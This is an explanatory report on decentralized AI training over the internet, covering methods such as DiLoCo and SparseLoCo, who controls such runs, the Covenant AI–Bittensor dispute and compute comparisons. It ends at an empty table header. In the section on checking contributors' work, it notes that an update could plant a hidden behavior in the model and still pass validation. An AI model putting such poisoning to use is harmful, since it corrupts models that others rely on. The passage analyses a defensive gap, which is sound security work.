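# Decentralized AI training collectives and the reach of national law

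## How many separate computers train one model over the internet

Decentralized AI training uses computers that belong to many independent people and companies to train one model, with the computers exchanging data over the ordinary internet. Most large models are instead trained in data centers controlled by a single firm. In a decentralized run, contributors lend or rent out hardware, and each contributor's machine, called a node, does part of the calculation. A coordinator decides which code and data the run uses, which nodes may join and what happens to the finished model. Startups such as Prime Intellect, Nous Research, Pluralis Research and Covenant AI have organized such runs, some with nodes on several continents. When a run crosses borders, which country's law applies to it, if any, depends partly on where the copies of the model are stored and what each contributor's machine does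 to them.

### Parameters, tokens and FLOP

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, used to predict what comes next in a text. The text is split into tokens, fragments about the size of a short word. In training, a computer processes a batch of tokens, predicts each next one and measures the error, called the loss. It then calculates how a small change to each parameter would affect the loss. The resulting list, with one number per parameter, is the gradient. A rule called an optimizer uses the gradient to adjust every parameter slightly to lower the loss. Each round of this process is called a step, and a large run takes hundreds of thousands of steps.

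Pre-training is the first and usually most expensive stage, in which the model learns from a large amount of text. Post-training covers the later stages that shape the model's skills and behavior.

The standard measure of how much computing went into a model is the number of FLOP, single arithmetic operations on numbers with a decimal point. When the model makes a prediction, each parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition per token, which is 2 FLOP. Working out the gradient costs about twice as much again, another 4. Hence the rule of thumb

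C = 6ND

where C is the training compute, N the number of parameters and D the number of tokens. Prime Intellect's INTELLECT-1 had 10 billion parameters and read 1 trillion tokens, so C = 6 × 10¹⁰ × 10¹² = 6 × 10²² FLOP. The same figure appears in Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025), a survey of the field by a research institute that tracks AI's growth.

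### Why ordinary training fails over home connections

The usual way to train one model on many chips is data parallelism. Each chip, or group of chips, holds a copy of the model and processes a different part of the batch. Before each update, they exchange and average their gradients so that the copies stay identical. Inside a data center, the links used for this exchange carry tens to hundreds of gigabytes per second.

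A typical home connection uploads about 60 megabits per second (Mbps). Epoch AI worked out what that would mean for DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model with 671 billion parameters. The gradient has 671 billion entries of 32 bits each, and the averaging moves roughly twice that volume over each node's link:

2 × 671 billion × 32 bits ÷ 60 Mbps ≈ 8 days

DeepSeek-V3 needed about 235,000 such exchanges, so the run would last some 5,000 years. By the same arithmetic, a node on such a line could exchange updates within ten minutes only if the model had about 600 million parameters or fewer, which is tiny by present standards.

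Besides slow links, training over the internet has to cope with machines that drop out. Every copy of the model must finish a step before any can begin the next, so one missing machine stops all the others. Data centers handle this by keeping spare machines and restarting from saved versions of the model. Meta's Llama 3 run stopped unexpectedly 419 times in 54 days, according to Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026) in *Agora*, the technical report on Pluralis's training system. When volunteers supply the machines, they write, nodes leave every few minutes, and a run that restarted each time would make little progress.

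### DiLoCo: train apart, then average

Most decentralized pre-training copes with slow internet links by having the computers exchange updates far less often. The method comes from Google DeepMind, where *DiLoCo* (short for Distributed Low-Communication; Douillard, Feng and colleagues, 2023) gave it the form that later runs adopted.

1. Every node starts from the same weights, θ.
2. Node i trains on its own share of the text for H ordinary steps without contacting the others, and ends at slightly different weights, θᵢ. In the main experiment H was 500.
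3. The node subtracts its new weights from the old ones: Δᵢ = θ − θᵢ. This difference is the pseudo-gradient. It packs 500 steps of learning into a list of the same length as a single gradient.
4. The nodes average their pseudo-gradients: Δ = (Δ₁ + … + Δₖ) ÷ k, for k nodes.
5. An outer optimizer applies Δ to the shared weights, and every node takes the result as its new starting point.

Suppose a parameter starts at 1.00, and local training moves it to 0.90 on one node and 0.94 on another. The pseudo-gradients are 0.10 and 0.06, which average to 0.08, so plain averaging would set the new shared value to 0.92. DiLoCo's outer optimizer adds momentum, which carries over part of the updates from earlier rounds and moves a parameter further when successive averages point the same way. Douillard and colleagues found that this worked much better than averaging alone.

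The eight nodes trained a model of 150 million parameters to a perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts unseen text) of 15.02. Ordinary data parallelism, with the same compute and data but 500 times the communication, did slightly worse, reaching 15.30. The models were very small, however.

*OpenDiLoCo* (Jaghouar, Ong and Hagemann, 2024) describes Prime Intellect's test of the method on four nodes in Canada, Finland, Texas and Delaware, connected by links of 127 to 935 Mbps. Each node trained alone for about 67.5 minutes before an exchange that took 300 seconds. At 1.1 billion parameters, perplexity was higher when the nodes exchanged less often. It was 11.14 with 500 local steps between exchanges and 10.76 with 125, compared with 10.52 for ordinary training.

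Adding nodes also lowers the quality of the trained model. Epoch AI estimates from later measurements that going from one node to eight has the same effect as cutting training compute by a factor of 1.5. By extrapolation, 10,000 nodes might need six times the compute of a centralized run, though nobody has measured a run with close to that many nodes.

### Sending less at each exchange

DiLoCo reduces how often nodes communicate, but each message is still as large as the model. Two kinds of compression shrink it. Quantization writes each number with fewer bits; INTELLECT-1 used 8 instead of 32. Sparsification leaves out most of the numbers, usually keeping only the k largest ("top-k"). Both methods lose information, so developers add error feedback, in which a node stores whatever it failed to send and adds it to its next update.

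Peng, Quesnelle and colleagues (*DeMo*, 2024) built an optimizer around this idea at Nous Research, which develops it further under the name DisTrO. Each node keeps its own momentum and divides it into blocks of 64 × 64 numbers. It applies a discrete cosine transform, the operation JPEG image compression is based on, to each block and sends only the few largest coefficients. It then subtracts part or all of what it sent from its momentum, so the remainder stays there and can be sent later. With eight coefficients per block, a node training a 300-million-parameter model sent 7.5 megabytes per step instead of 637, with no loss of accuracy on three standard tests. However, DeMo nodes still exchange data at every step.

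SparseLoCo joins the two economies. Sarfi, Thérien and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming the Communication-Performance Tradeoff in LLM Pretraining*, developed it at Covenant AI. Node r trains alone for H steps, as in DiLoCo, and then computes

Δᵣ = θ − θᵣ

sᵣ = Q(Top-k(βeᵣ + Δᵣ))

new eᵣ = βeᵣ + Δᵣ − sᵣ

new θ = θ − α × (average of all sᵣ)

Here eᵣ is the store of unsent corrections, and β, set at 0.95, slowly shrinks old entries. Top-k picks the largest values, Q quantizes them, sᵣ is the message that leaves the node, and α is the size of the shared step. If one parameter's correction is 0.30 and is too small to be picked, and the next round adds another 0.30, the stored total becomes 0.95 × 0.30 + 0.30 = 0.585. A small but steady correction therefore accumulates until it is large enough to send.

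These equations leave out DiLoCo's outer momentum because the store eᵣ has much the same effect, since it too accumulates whatever persists from round to round. When Sarfi and colleagues simply added top-k selection to DiLoCo, the results were poor. To check the similarity between the store and momentum, they gave each node its own momentum and deleted the largest entries after every exchange. The final loss was 2.761, compared with 2.760 for standard DiLoCo and 2.868 for DiLoCo without momentum.

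They then used each method to train a 512-million-parameter model on eight nodes. In the table, the total is the size of one update multiplied by the number of exchanges, and a lower loss is better.

| Method | One update | Exchanges | Total per node | Final loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary data parallelism | 1.02 GB | 2,445 | about 2,500 GB | 2.69 |
| DiLoCo | 512 MB | 163 | about 84 GB | 2.76 |
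| DeMo, 0.78% of values sent | 10 MB | 2,445 | about 24 GB | 2.83 |
| SparseLoCo, 3.12% of values sent | 17 MB | 163 | about 2.8 GB | 2.70 |

SparseLoCo's developers ran this comparison, and DeMo looks worse in it than in the tests by Peng and colleagues. Still, a nearly 900-fold saving over ordinary training, with almost the same loss, is hard to dismiss.

*Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes how Covenant AI used the method for a 72-billion-parameter model of the same name. The software divides the weights into chunks of 4,096 and sends 64 values from each. Each value takes 2 bits, and its position within the chunk takes another 12, since 2¹² = 4,096. One chunk therefore takes 64 × 14 = 896 bits, about 1/146 of the 4,096 × 32 = 131,072 bits needed to send every value at 32 bits. Nodes exchanged updates only once every 30 steps, so the total traffic was less than 1/4,000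 of what full updates at every step would have needed.

Lidin and colleagues report that each round took 20 minutes of computing and 70 seconds of communication. The links must have been faster than the 110 Mbps upload limit they assume, because a compressed update for 72 billion parameters is still about 2 gigabytes, which would take more than two minutes to upload at that speed. Even so, 70 seconds is far shorter than the eight-day exchange.

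### Splitting the model between nodes

All of these methods require every node to hold the entire model, a limit that *Pretraining A Large Language Model using Distributed GPUs* (Zhang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) also points out. For Covenant-72B, a node needed at least eight Nvidia B200 chips. *Orion-100B* (Cruz), a report from the rival developer Macrocosmos, estimates that such a node costs about $50 an hour to rent.

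The alternative is to split the model by layers. A language model processes text in a fixed sequence of layers, so one node can hold the first few and pass its intermediate results, called activations, to a node that holds the next few. The last node computes the loss, and the corrections travel back along the same route. A gaming card can take part because it needs room for only a slice of the model. But the nodes must exchange data during every training step, and DiLoCo's method of leaving long gaps between exchanges does not reduce this traffic.

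In *Pluralis' Multi-party Training Stack*, Snewin gives the example of a model with 7.5 billion parameters and 32 layers. The activations for one passage of about 4,000 tokens total 67 megabytes. At 100 Mbps, they take about 5 seconds to reach the next layer and almost 3 minutes to cross all 32, and a training run requires hundreds of thousands of passes through all the layers. Compressing the activations by a factor of 100 cuts the transfer time between layers from about 5 seconds to 0.05.

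That compression comes from *Subspace Networks* (Ramasinghe, Ajanthan and colleagues, 2025). The method keeps the output of each block of layers within a small subspace, a restricted set of directions shared by all nodes. A node sends only the coordinates within the subspace, and the receiver rebuilds the full activations from them. Rebuilding loses nothing because the restriction is part of the model from the start. In the paper's experiments, a model trained across nodes on 80 Mbps links learned as well per step as one trained in a data center with 100 Gbps connections.

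In Agora, Pluralis combines this with a looser form of data parallelism, in which nodes don't exchange gradients at every step. In the run that Avraham and colleagues describe, the software split the model into seven stages, and many nodes held copies of each stage. A separate program, the trainer, held no weights. It sent each piece of text to one available node per stage, favoring fast ones, and carried the activations between them. If a node dropped out, the trainer chose another with the same stage. Nodes with the same stage took their own training steps and averaged a small fraction of their weights every 20 steps. A new node downloaded a saved copy of its stage, then spent 400 steps absorbing the others' averages and 100 more warming up its optimizer before its contribution counted. This flexibility made the run less efficient than a comparable data center setup, and it processed 63%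 as many tokens per unit of compute. Pluralis' *What is Agora?* outlines the latest version, in which nodes pass activations directly to one another.

Avraham and colleagues stress that no participant ever holds the full weights. This is true for contributors, unlike in the DiLoCo family, where every node has a complete model on its disk. It is less clear for Pluralis itself, because its own nodes regularly saved copies of the stages to cloud storage, and anyone with all seven stages can presumably put the model together.

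### Decentralized reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning, a form of post-training, suits scattered hardware better than pre-training does. The model generates several answers to a problem with a checkable solution, a program scores them, and the optimizer makes the better-scoring ones more likely. Most of the computing goes into generating answers, which a node can do on its own for a long time.

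Prime Intellect's INTELLECT-2, a model of 32 billion parameters, is the best-documented case. *INTELLECT-2* (Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues, 2025) explains that anyone with suitable hardware could run a node that answered mathematics and programming problems. The nodes sent their answers to a trusted cluster, which alone computed the updates and sent the new weights out through relay servers. Each broadcast moved 62 gigabytes and took 14 minutes on average. To avoid idling, the nodes kept answering problems with weights two or more steps old. In a trial on a much smaller model, delays of up to four steps did no visible harm. The answering nodes used about 4.5 times as much compute as the cluster.

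Later systems have kept this division of labor. *ECHO-2* (2026) has one central learner and a fixed limit on how stale an answer may be. *AuroraRL* (2026) reports that existing systems take more than 100 seconds to deliver even an 8-billion-parameter model, so it sends out only the changes to the weights. But some training methods, such as teaching a small model from a larger one, need answers from nearly current weights, according to *Train High, Ship Low* (2026). Nous Research also plans to take its network beyond pre-training, first to other post-training and eventually to reinforcement learning, according to its *The Next Phase of Psyche*.

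"Decentralized run" covers two different arrangements. Under DiLoCo, every contributor's node changes the model, whereas in INTELLECT-2, contributors supplied training data and one cluster made all the changes.

### Checking work from strangers

A permissioned run, such as INTELLECT-1 or Nous Research's Consilience, admits only contributors whom the coordinator has approved. A permissionless run, such as Covenant-72B or INTELLECT-2, admits anyone who meets the technical requirements. Those requirements can be hard to meet. Cruz objects that a run whose nodes need eight B200 chips is permissionless in its protocol, but "almost no one can join".

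Once strangers can join, some may send junk to collect a reward, and others may try to spoil the model. Covenant AI's answer is Gauntlet, which Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs*, first used on a smaller model. A validator, a computer that scores contributions, takes a node's update Δ and a random sample of text D and calculates

LossScore = L(θ, D) − L(θ − βΔ, D)

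L is the loss, and β is a small step size, unrelated to the β in SparseLoCo. The validator measures the loss, applies a little of the update, and measures the loss again. If the loss falls from 2.50 to 2.49, the score is 0.01; a harmful update scores below zero. Raw scores vary a lot between rounds, so Gauntlet turns them into a ranking, much as chess ratings are calculated from individual games. The ranking affects each node's pay and determines which nodes' updates enter the average.

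A node could still skip the training and copy another node's good update. To catch this, Gauntlet assigns each node its own portion of text and compares the update's score on that portion with its score on random text. Training on the assigned portion should improve the model more there, while a copied update shows no such difference. Quicker checks, which cover many more nodes per round, test whether the update arrived on time and in the right format, and whether a few sample weights match the validator's copy. The software also scales all updates to a similar size so that no single node can dominate the average.

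Lidin and colleagues concede that the system remains vulnerable to malicious behavior that the score does not detect, and to a single bad update that gets in before the node's rating drops. The first gap seems more serious. LossScore measures only whether a model gets better at predicting ordinary text, so an update that achieved this while also planting a hidden behavior would presumably pass.

Other runs check the calculation itself. In INTELLECT-2, each node sent a compact fingerprint of the model's internal state with its answers. A validator could recompute the fingerprint up to 100 times faster than the node had written the answer, and reject the work if the node had used a different model. Jaghouar and colleagues also assigned each node its problems so that nobody could pick the easy ones. At Pluralis, a gatekeeper program verifies that a node is running the official software. Snewin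 calls the version of this check in the company's first public run "a weak form of verification".

### Neighboring kinds of training

Large companies use the same mathematics to join their own data centers. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), by a Google team, describes a system in which groups of chips train independently while a central program merges whatever updates have arrived, so a failure in one group does not halt the rest. In simulations with 2.4 million chips, splitting the system into 16 groups raised the share of time spent on useful work from 40% to 86%. Unlike such a system, where one owner controls every machine, a decentralized run uses machines belonging to parties who may not know each other's names.

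Douillard and colleagues present DiLoCo as a variant of the best-known federated learning algorithm. Federated learning is usually used to protect privacy. Phones or hospitals train on records that never leave them, and share only the model updates. Decentralized runs are instead meant to pool computing power. Sarfi and colleagues note that the nodes in these runs train on evenly divided pieces of a common web dataset, which mostly avoids the problem of reconciling very different private datasets.

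A model doesn't have to be trained in a decentralized way to be open. LLM360 trained its open 65-billion-parameter model, K2, on a conventional cluster. Prime Intellect returned to centralized training for INTELLECT-3, the successor to its best-known decentralized run, and published those weights too.

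## Who controls a decentralized training run

A contributor to INTELLECT-2 supplied a machine and an internet connection, and could leave at any time. Prime Intellect made nearly all the other decisions. Other runs divide control differently, so it helps to consider each of the coordinator's jobs separately. Someone has to choose the code, data and nodes, score the nodes' work, store their updates, pay contributors who expect payment, and decide whether to publish the weights. Usually some person or company can also halt the run.

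The table shows who did these jobs in one project from each of four groups. The entries on halting are inferences from how the systems work.

| Job | Prime Intellect (INTELLECT-2) | Nous Research (Psyche network) | Pluralis (Pluralis-8B) | Covenant AI (Covenant-72B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing the code | Prime Intellect | Nous | Pluralis | Covenant AI |
| Picking the data | Prime Intellect | Nous | Pluralis | Covenant AI |
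| Admitting nodes | Company software sends invitations | Nous's approved list, at least at first | Pluralis's gatekeeper program | Open to anyone with the hardware |
| Scoring work | Company's validator | Checks built into the network | Gatekeeper checks each node's software | Validator running Covenant AI's software |
| Storing updates | Company's cluster and relay servers | Nodes send them to one another | Nodes, with copies in Pluralis's cloud storage | Contributors' accounts at Cloudflare |
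| Paying contributors | Rewards for work that passes the checks | Incentives through the network | Shared ownership is the stated aim | Tokens from the Bittensor network |
| Halting the run | Prime Intellect | Nous, or whoever controls the contract on the Solana blockchain | Pluralis | Covenant AI; Cloudflare could interrupt it |
| Publishing the weights | Prime Intellect | Nous | Pluralis, which has every saved part | Covenant AI |

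Gensyn is a fifth startup in the field. *Pluralis raises $7.6 million from prominent investors to take on OpenAI* (Weiss, 2025) lists Gensyn and Prime Intellect among the firms already exploring ways to train models on scattered computers.

### Steering a run

In all four groups, the developer wrote the code and chose the data. They differ mainly in how they dealt with the nodes.

Prime Intellect kept close control over the machines in its INTELLECT-2 training run, although strangers could contribute them. According to Jaghouar and colleagues, a contributor first installed a program that checked the hardware and sent its details and internet address to a directory. The machine, or node, then waited until a central program called the orchestrator found it there and sent a signed invitation. Once it had joined, the node regularly signaled that it was still working, and the company could read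 its logs, give it new tasks or restart it. The relay servers that distributed new model weights accepted connections only from nodes on the active list, so Prime Intellect could quickly shut out a misbehaving machine. A blockchain, a shared record that many computers maintain, listed each node's contributions and the owner of the run.

The developers considered letting nodes pass the weights to one another, but decided against it because it would have been more complicated and would have revealed contributors' IP addresses to each other, which an attacker could use. The precaution was sensible, but it left one company with the addresses of all the machines.

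Covenant AI did not choose its contributors, but it too directed the run while it was under way. Lidin and colleagues picked the text, converted it into tokens and put it in online storage, from which the nodes downloaded their portions. When fewer contributors than expected took part, the team extended the training schedule, holding the learning rate (the size of each local training step) constant for 13,500 steps. Later, when progress slowed, they reduced the size of the shared update from 1 to 0.65. They carried out the final stage of training, on 14.8 billion tokens, outside the network. Contributors influenced these decisions only through whether they took part.

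### Nous's claim of "no human intermediary"

Nous Research has made the boldest claim of the four, writing in its post on the next phase of Psyche that smart contracts on Solana coordinate the network's runs "with no human intermediary". Solana is a blockchain, and a smart contract is a program that the blockchain's computers execute automatically. According to Nous Research's *Introducing Hermes 4.3*, the contract keeps the agreed state of the run, while the training updates travel directly between the nodes.

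The claim is plausible as a description of the bookkeeping. A contract can move a run from one round to the next without anyone at Nous having to act. But in the same post, Nous announced that it would use Psyche to train a new version of Hermes, its main series of models. Nous chose the starting point, a 36-billion-parameter model from the Chinese company ByteDance, for its abilities and convenient size. It also named six datasets it was mixing for future models and planned experiments to find the best recipe. People made all these choices, which largely determine what kind of model results.

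People also decided which machines could take part. Nous Research's *ANNOUNCING NOUS PSYCHE ON SOLANA* describes a plan to screen hardware providers centrally during the network's trial phase and open the network to everyone "over time". The permissioned Consilience run took place during that phase.

Hermes 4.3, which Nous calls its first production model post-trained entirely on Psyche, is a good test of the claim. Nous trained it twice, once on 24 Psyche nodes in data centers and once conventionally. The Psyche version did better on a set of tests, and Nous released it as the main model and the conventional version as a research artifact. Nous made that decision without the contract. It also didn't need the network to get a model of this kind, since it already had one from the conventional run.

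Someone may control even the Solana program that does the bookkeeping. Whoever holds a program's upgrade key can replace its code until they give up the key. Anyone can look up whether such a key exists, but the blockchain shows only an account, not the person who controls it. Nous names no keyholder in these announcements.

### Who supplies the hardware and storage

Companies with no say in a run's design may still be able to stop it. Covenant-72B is the clearest case. Each contributor had to upload updates to a storage account at Cloudflare, an American internet infrastructure company, and share its credentials. The validator and the other nodes then downloaded the updates. Lidin and colleagues chose this setup because uploads were fast, Cloudflare distributed the files quickly and the nodes didn't need to connect directly to one another. If Cloudflare had closed the accounts, the run would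 have stopped, at least until the team found another provider.

INTELLECT-2 also depended on Cloudflare, which protected the servers that nodes used to reach the company's programs. The finished weights of INTELLECT-1, Consilience and Covenant-72B are all on Hugging Face, a website for sharing models. Dependence on Hugging Face matters less, because anyone who has downloaded the weights can upload them elsewhere.

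The hardware came from fewer sources than the word "decentralized" suggests. Few private individuals own eight B200 chips, the minimum for a Covenant-72B node, so most contributors presumably were businesses or rented from them. For its first public test in 2024, Nous trained a 15-billion-parameter model on computers from the commercial suppliers Oracle, Northern Data, Lambda Labs, Crusoe and the Andromeda Cluster.

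The developer, Pluralis, ran a live dashboard for Pluralis-8B, the training run that Avraham and colleagues describe. A copy from May 19, 2026, attributed 92% of the computing power to machines operated by Pluralis and 8% to contributors. The total was about 28,400 trillion operations per second at full speed, roughly what 29 Nvidia H100 chips can do, so the contributors' share was equal to little more than two such chips.

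The snapshot shows a single moment in a long run, and the proportions may have been different at other times. Pluralis counts 330 contributor nodes over the whole run, whereas the dashboard showed 61 nodes of all kinds. The two figures are compatible if contributors came and went and many of them brought small machines. Pluralis disclosed the split by publishing the dashboard. Still, the snapshot suggests that the number of nodes is a poor measure of how widely a run is shared. The split also seems at odds with the company's aim of having "the collective" own its models.

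### Covenant AI's break with Bittensor

Covenant AI built its model on Bittensor, a blockchain network that pays for AI work in its own token, TAO. The network is divided into subnets, each run by a different team and dedicated to a different kind of work. Newly issued tokens, called emissions, go to the subnets, which pass them on to contributors. Each of Covenant AI's subnets also had its own token, called alpha, and trading in alpha changed the subnet's share of emissions. Covenant AI's scoring software determined how a subnet's income was divided among contributors, but the size of that income depended on Bittensor's rules and on traders.

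On April 9, 2026, Covenant AI announced that it was leaving Bittensor. Officially, three people manage upgrades to the network through a multisig, an account that requires signatures from several keyholders. Covenant AI's founder, Sam Dare, called this "decentralization theatre" and wrote that Jacob Steeves, a co-founder of Bittensor, had effective control over the three and made changes whenever he liked (The Block, *'It is decentralization theatre': Covenant AI exits Bittensor, TAO drops 15%*, 2026).

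Dare also accused Steeves of suspending emissions to Covenant AI's subnets, taking away the team's power to moderate its own chat channels, retiring its subnet infrastructure without its consent, and putting pressure on the team with large, visible token sales during their disputes. The price of TAO fell from $338 to $285 within two hours.

Steeves replied the next day, and The Block's *Bittensor co-founder denies suspending subnet emissions after Covenant AI exit* (2026) goes through his answers:

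- He could not suspend emissions. He had sold some of his alpha because Covenant AI's subnets were not running, and this had affected emissions in the same way as anyone else's sale.
- He had temporarily stopped Dare from deleting posts, which he considered honest criticism, but had later restored that ability. He had not removed Dare as a moderator.
- He did not know what the accusation about infrastructure meant.
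- His sales amounted to less than 1% of what he had invested in Dare's teams.

He did not respond to the charge that he controlled the network's upgrades.

On emissions, both men may be partly right. If a team's income depends on trading, a founder with large holdings can reduce it without any special privilege. The episode in the chat channel is harder to reconcile with Steeves's claim that he had no more privileges than other TAO holders, since presumably few of them could have stopped Dare from deleting posts. On the evening of Dare's announcement, Steeves also said on social media that Bittensor would introduce a new kind of subnet ownership, based on how long a team locks up its tokens. This shows that he expected the network to adopt the rule, but it doesn't prove that he controlled the upgrade keys.

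Covenant AI's subnets also had someone in charge. Steeves wrote that the team's departure would produce the first Bittensor subnets to run "headless", which implies that the existing ones had leaders. The departure did not affect access to the finished model, because Covenant AI had already published the weights under a license that lets anyone use them.

### The companies and their investors

Two of the four groups are clearly American companies. The other two have publicly named founders, but their legal form is harder to establish.

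| Group | Legal entity | Place of registration | Offices | Main investors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prime Intellect | Prime Intellect, Inc. | Probably Delaware | San Francisco | Radical Ventures, Founders Fund, Nvidia, Intel, Dell |
| Nous Research | Nous Research, Inc. | Delaware | Austin or New York; sources conflict | Paradigm, Robot Ventures, Union Square Ventures, Nvidia, Microsoft |
| Pluralis | A company; its website gives no full legal name | Not on its website | Not on its website | CoinFund, Union Square Ventures |
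| Covenant AI | None named in its technical report | Not in its technical report | Not in its technical report | Jacob Steeves, by his own account |

*INTELLECT-3* (Senghaas, Obeid and colleagues, 2025) carries Prime Intellect's corporate name on its title page. The evidence linking the company to Delaware is thin. The investment firm CoinFund's job board lists the company in San Francisco and Dover, the capital of Delaware (CoinFund, *Prime Intellect*). Many American startups register in that state without having any staff there.

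Prime Intellect has moved far from its original plan. In 2024 it wanted to pool surplus computing power from around the world so that researchers could build open models together (Rowe, 2024, *AI startup Prime Intellect raises $5.5M to build high-powered, decentralized research platform*). It later trained INTELLECT-3 on a centralized cluster of 512 Nvidia H200 chips, according to its release announcement for the model. It now sells hosted training and rents out computing power. Its *$130M Series A to Build the Open Superintelligence Stack* reports more than 6,000 customers and over $100 million in annualized revenue.

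That funding round, in July 2026, valued the company at $1 billion, according to Axios (2026). Founders Fund had led an earlier round of $15 million, according to Sacra. Individual investors in the July round included Matthew Prince of Cloudflare, whose services INTELLECT-2 had used. Journalists disagree about what kind of business Prime Intellect is. Palazzolo, in *Neocloud Prime Intellect Acquires Startup To Speed Up Inference*, calls it a "neocloud", a new type of cloud provider. Hemmadi (2026), in *Radical Ventures leads US$130M financing for AI model maker Prime Intellect*, places it among the "neolabs", young companies building models to rival those of OpenAI and Anthropic.

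Nous Research's *Terms of Service*, last updated in November 2026, identify the company as a Delaware corporation, apply California law and send most disputes to arbitration in Cupertino. They define the services covered as Nous's portal, its programming interface, two applications and its merchandise store. The Psyche network is not included, so a person who contributes hardware to it may not be bound by these terms.

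It is unclear where Nous Research has its main office. The Chinese news report *5.1亿！Hermes开发商被曝新融资，估值冲上百亿* (茄子, 2026) places it in Austin, while ZoomInfo's *How Much Did Nous Research Raise?* gives New York.

Nous's early backers came largely from the cryptocurrency world. The investment firm Paradigm provided almost all of a $50 million round in 2025, which valued the company's tokens at $1 billion, according to a source quoted by Fortune (2025). In July 2026 Nous was in talks to raise at least $75 million at a valuation of $1.5 billion, according to The Block's *Decentralized AI project Nous Research in talks to raise $75M* (2026). By October it had raised $90 million at that valuation, from investors including Nvidia, Samsung and Microsoft's venture fund M12. Dina (2026), in *Nous Research raises $90M to bring Hermes AI agent to businesses*, writes that the money will pay for a business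 version of Hermes Agent, a program that carries out tasks for its user, a plan that does not include Psyche.

Decentralized training is now one of several activities at both companies. They have customers and investors to satisfy, and could presumably drop it without going out of business.

Less is known about Pluralis. In March 2025, Weiss reported that it had raised $7.6 million by selling equity and rights to any tokens it later issued. Selling equity requires a company, so Pluralis must have one somewhere. Its founder and chief executive is Alexander Long, a former Amazon engineer. Lidin and colleagues list their affiliation as Covenant AI, except for two researchers at Mila, an AI institute in Montreal. They do not give Covenant AI's country or corporate form.

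### Three example runs

These cases suggest three simplified types of run, which differ in how easily an outsider could find the people in charge.

In a company-led run, a registered company writes the code, picks the data, approves the nodes and publishes the weights. Contributors in several countries lend or rent out their hardware under the company's rules. INTELLECT-1 is an example. INTELLECT-2 and Pluralis-8B are close to this arrangement, as is Hermes 4.3, even though its bookkeeping was done through a contract on Solana.

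A foundation-and-token run splits these jobs among several parties. A foundation looks after the protocol (the shared rules and software). It also serves as the protocol's legal wrapper, an organization that can own property and sign contracts. A development team, which may be a separate company, prepares the training. Anyone with the right hardware can join and earn tokens for accepted work. A few keyholders can upgrade the protocol, and large token holders influence where the money goes.

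Covenant-72B came closest to this type while it was on Bittensor. Psyche may be heading the same way. Investors have already valued Nous's tokens, and Lidin and colleagues got the Consilience weights from a Hugging Face account called PsycheFoundation, although the account name does not prove that a registered foundation exists.

The leaderless run has no legal entity. Anonymous maintainers look after the code, contributors use pseudonyms, and nodes exchange updates directly. Copies of the weights spread through file-sharing networks, and no single person can shut the run down. None of the four groups has organized such a run, though Prime Intellect and Nous have published training software that others could adapt. Someone would still have to choose the data and the starting weights, and decide which version of the code to use when maintainers disagreed, but outsiders would not know who these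 people were.

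## How close the largest decentralized runs come to the frontier

Covenant-72B appears to be the largest decentralized pre-training run so far, and it used roughly a thousandth of the compute of a leading company's 2025 model. Compute is only one measure of these runs' distance from the frontier, meaning the most capable models and largest training runs of the day. A modest run can still produce a good model, especially if it starts from another developer's published weights. The amount of computing power a network can combine at one time also matters, because it determines how long a larger run would take.

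### Training compute

The table applies the rule C = 6ND to the main decentralized pre-training runs.

| Run | Date | Parameters | Tokens | Nodes | Compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | 2024 | 10 billion | 1 trillion | up to 14 at once | 6.0 × 10²² |
| Consilience 40B | 2025 | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | – | 2.9 × 10²³ |
| Covenant-72B | March 2026 | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | up to 20 at once, at least 70 in all | 4.8 × 10²³ |
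| Pluralis-8B | May–June 2026 | 8.6 billion | 500 billion | about 60 contributors' nodes at once, 330 in all | 2.6 × 10²² |
| Pluralis-13B | September 2026 | 13 billion | 62.4 billion | – | 4.9 × 10²¹ |

These totals are approximate. Templar's *Checkpoint One*, a progress note on Covenant-72B, warned that the system could not count tokens exactly. Pluralis measured 3.1 × 10²² FLOP for Pluralis-8B, a little more than the formula gives, presumably because its nodes repeated part of each calculation to save memory. The Consilience figure is the least certain. Epoch AI puts the largest runs before Covenant-72B at up to 6 × 10²³ FLOP, and of the three it names, only Consilience could have reached that. If the estimate is right, Consilience used slightly more compute than Covenant-72B.

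Hermes 4.3 is not in the table because only its post-training was decentralized. Nous Research post-trained the 36-billion-parameter model on 24 nodes, which together processed 144,000 tokens per second.

In December 2025, Epoch AI estimated that xAI's Grok 4, its example of a frontier model, had used 1,000 times as much compute as the largest decentralized runs. At the top of Epoch AI's range, that is about 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP, or 1,300 times the total for Covenant-72B. Leading companies rarely publish the compute behind their newest models, so any figure for late 2026 is an extrapolation. If frontier runs kept growing fivefold a year, the rate Epoch AI reported, the largest would now use about 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP, more than 6,000 times as much as Covenant-72B.

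Marin 535B may be a fairer comparison, since its developers also work outside the big companies and publish their code, data and results as they go. Marin began at Stanford University, and the nonprofit Open Athena now employs its full-time engineers. They train the model on a single cluster. It is a mixture of experts, so each token passes through only some of its parameters, about 23 billion of 535 billion, and the formula uses the smaller number. The Chinese technology site Huxiu's *535B大模型“直播”训练三个月* (2026) reports a plan to train on 18.75 trillion tokens, so C = 6 × 2.3 × 10¹⁰ × 1.875 × 10¹³ ≈ 2.6 × 10²⁴. The article's own figure is 2.7 × 10²⁴, nearly six times the compute of Covenant-72B.

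The cluster has 11 Nvidia systems of 72 chips each, or 792 chips, while Covenant-72B used about 160 at full strength. According to Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026), the family foundation of Nvidia chief executive Jensen Huang donated the compute, and pre-training was due to end on December 1, 2026. Hall (2026), in *Marin 535B-A23B launch note*, writes that the team grew from one full-time employee to ten in about a year and that its earlier models had used up to 10²³ FLOP. The donation therefore helped a ten-person team increase the compute used in its largest run about 27-fold. An open project that needs computing power may benefit more from one rich donor than from many contributors.

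### Quality of the finished models

Lidin and colleagues compared Covenant-72B with two models of similar size trained on conventional clusters, LLM360's K2 and Meta's LLaMA-2-70B, and with two earlier decentralized models. The scores are the percentages of multiple-choice questions the models answered correctly before post-training.

| Test | Random guessing | INTELLECT-1 | Consilience 40B | Covenant-72B | K2 | LLaMA-2-70B |
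|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
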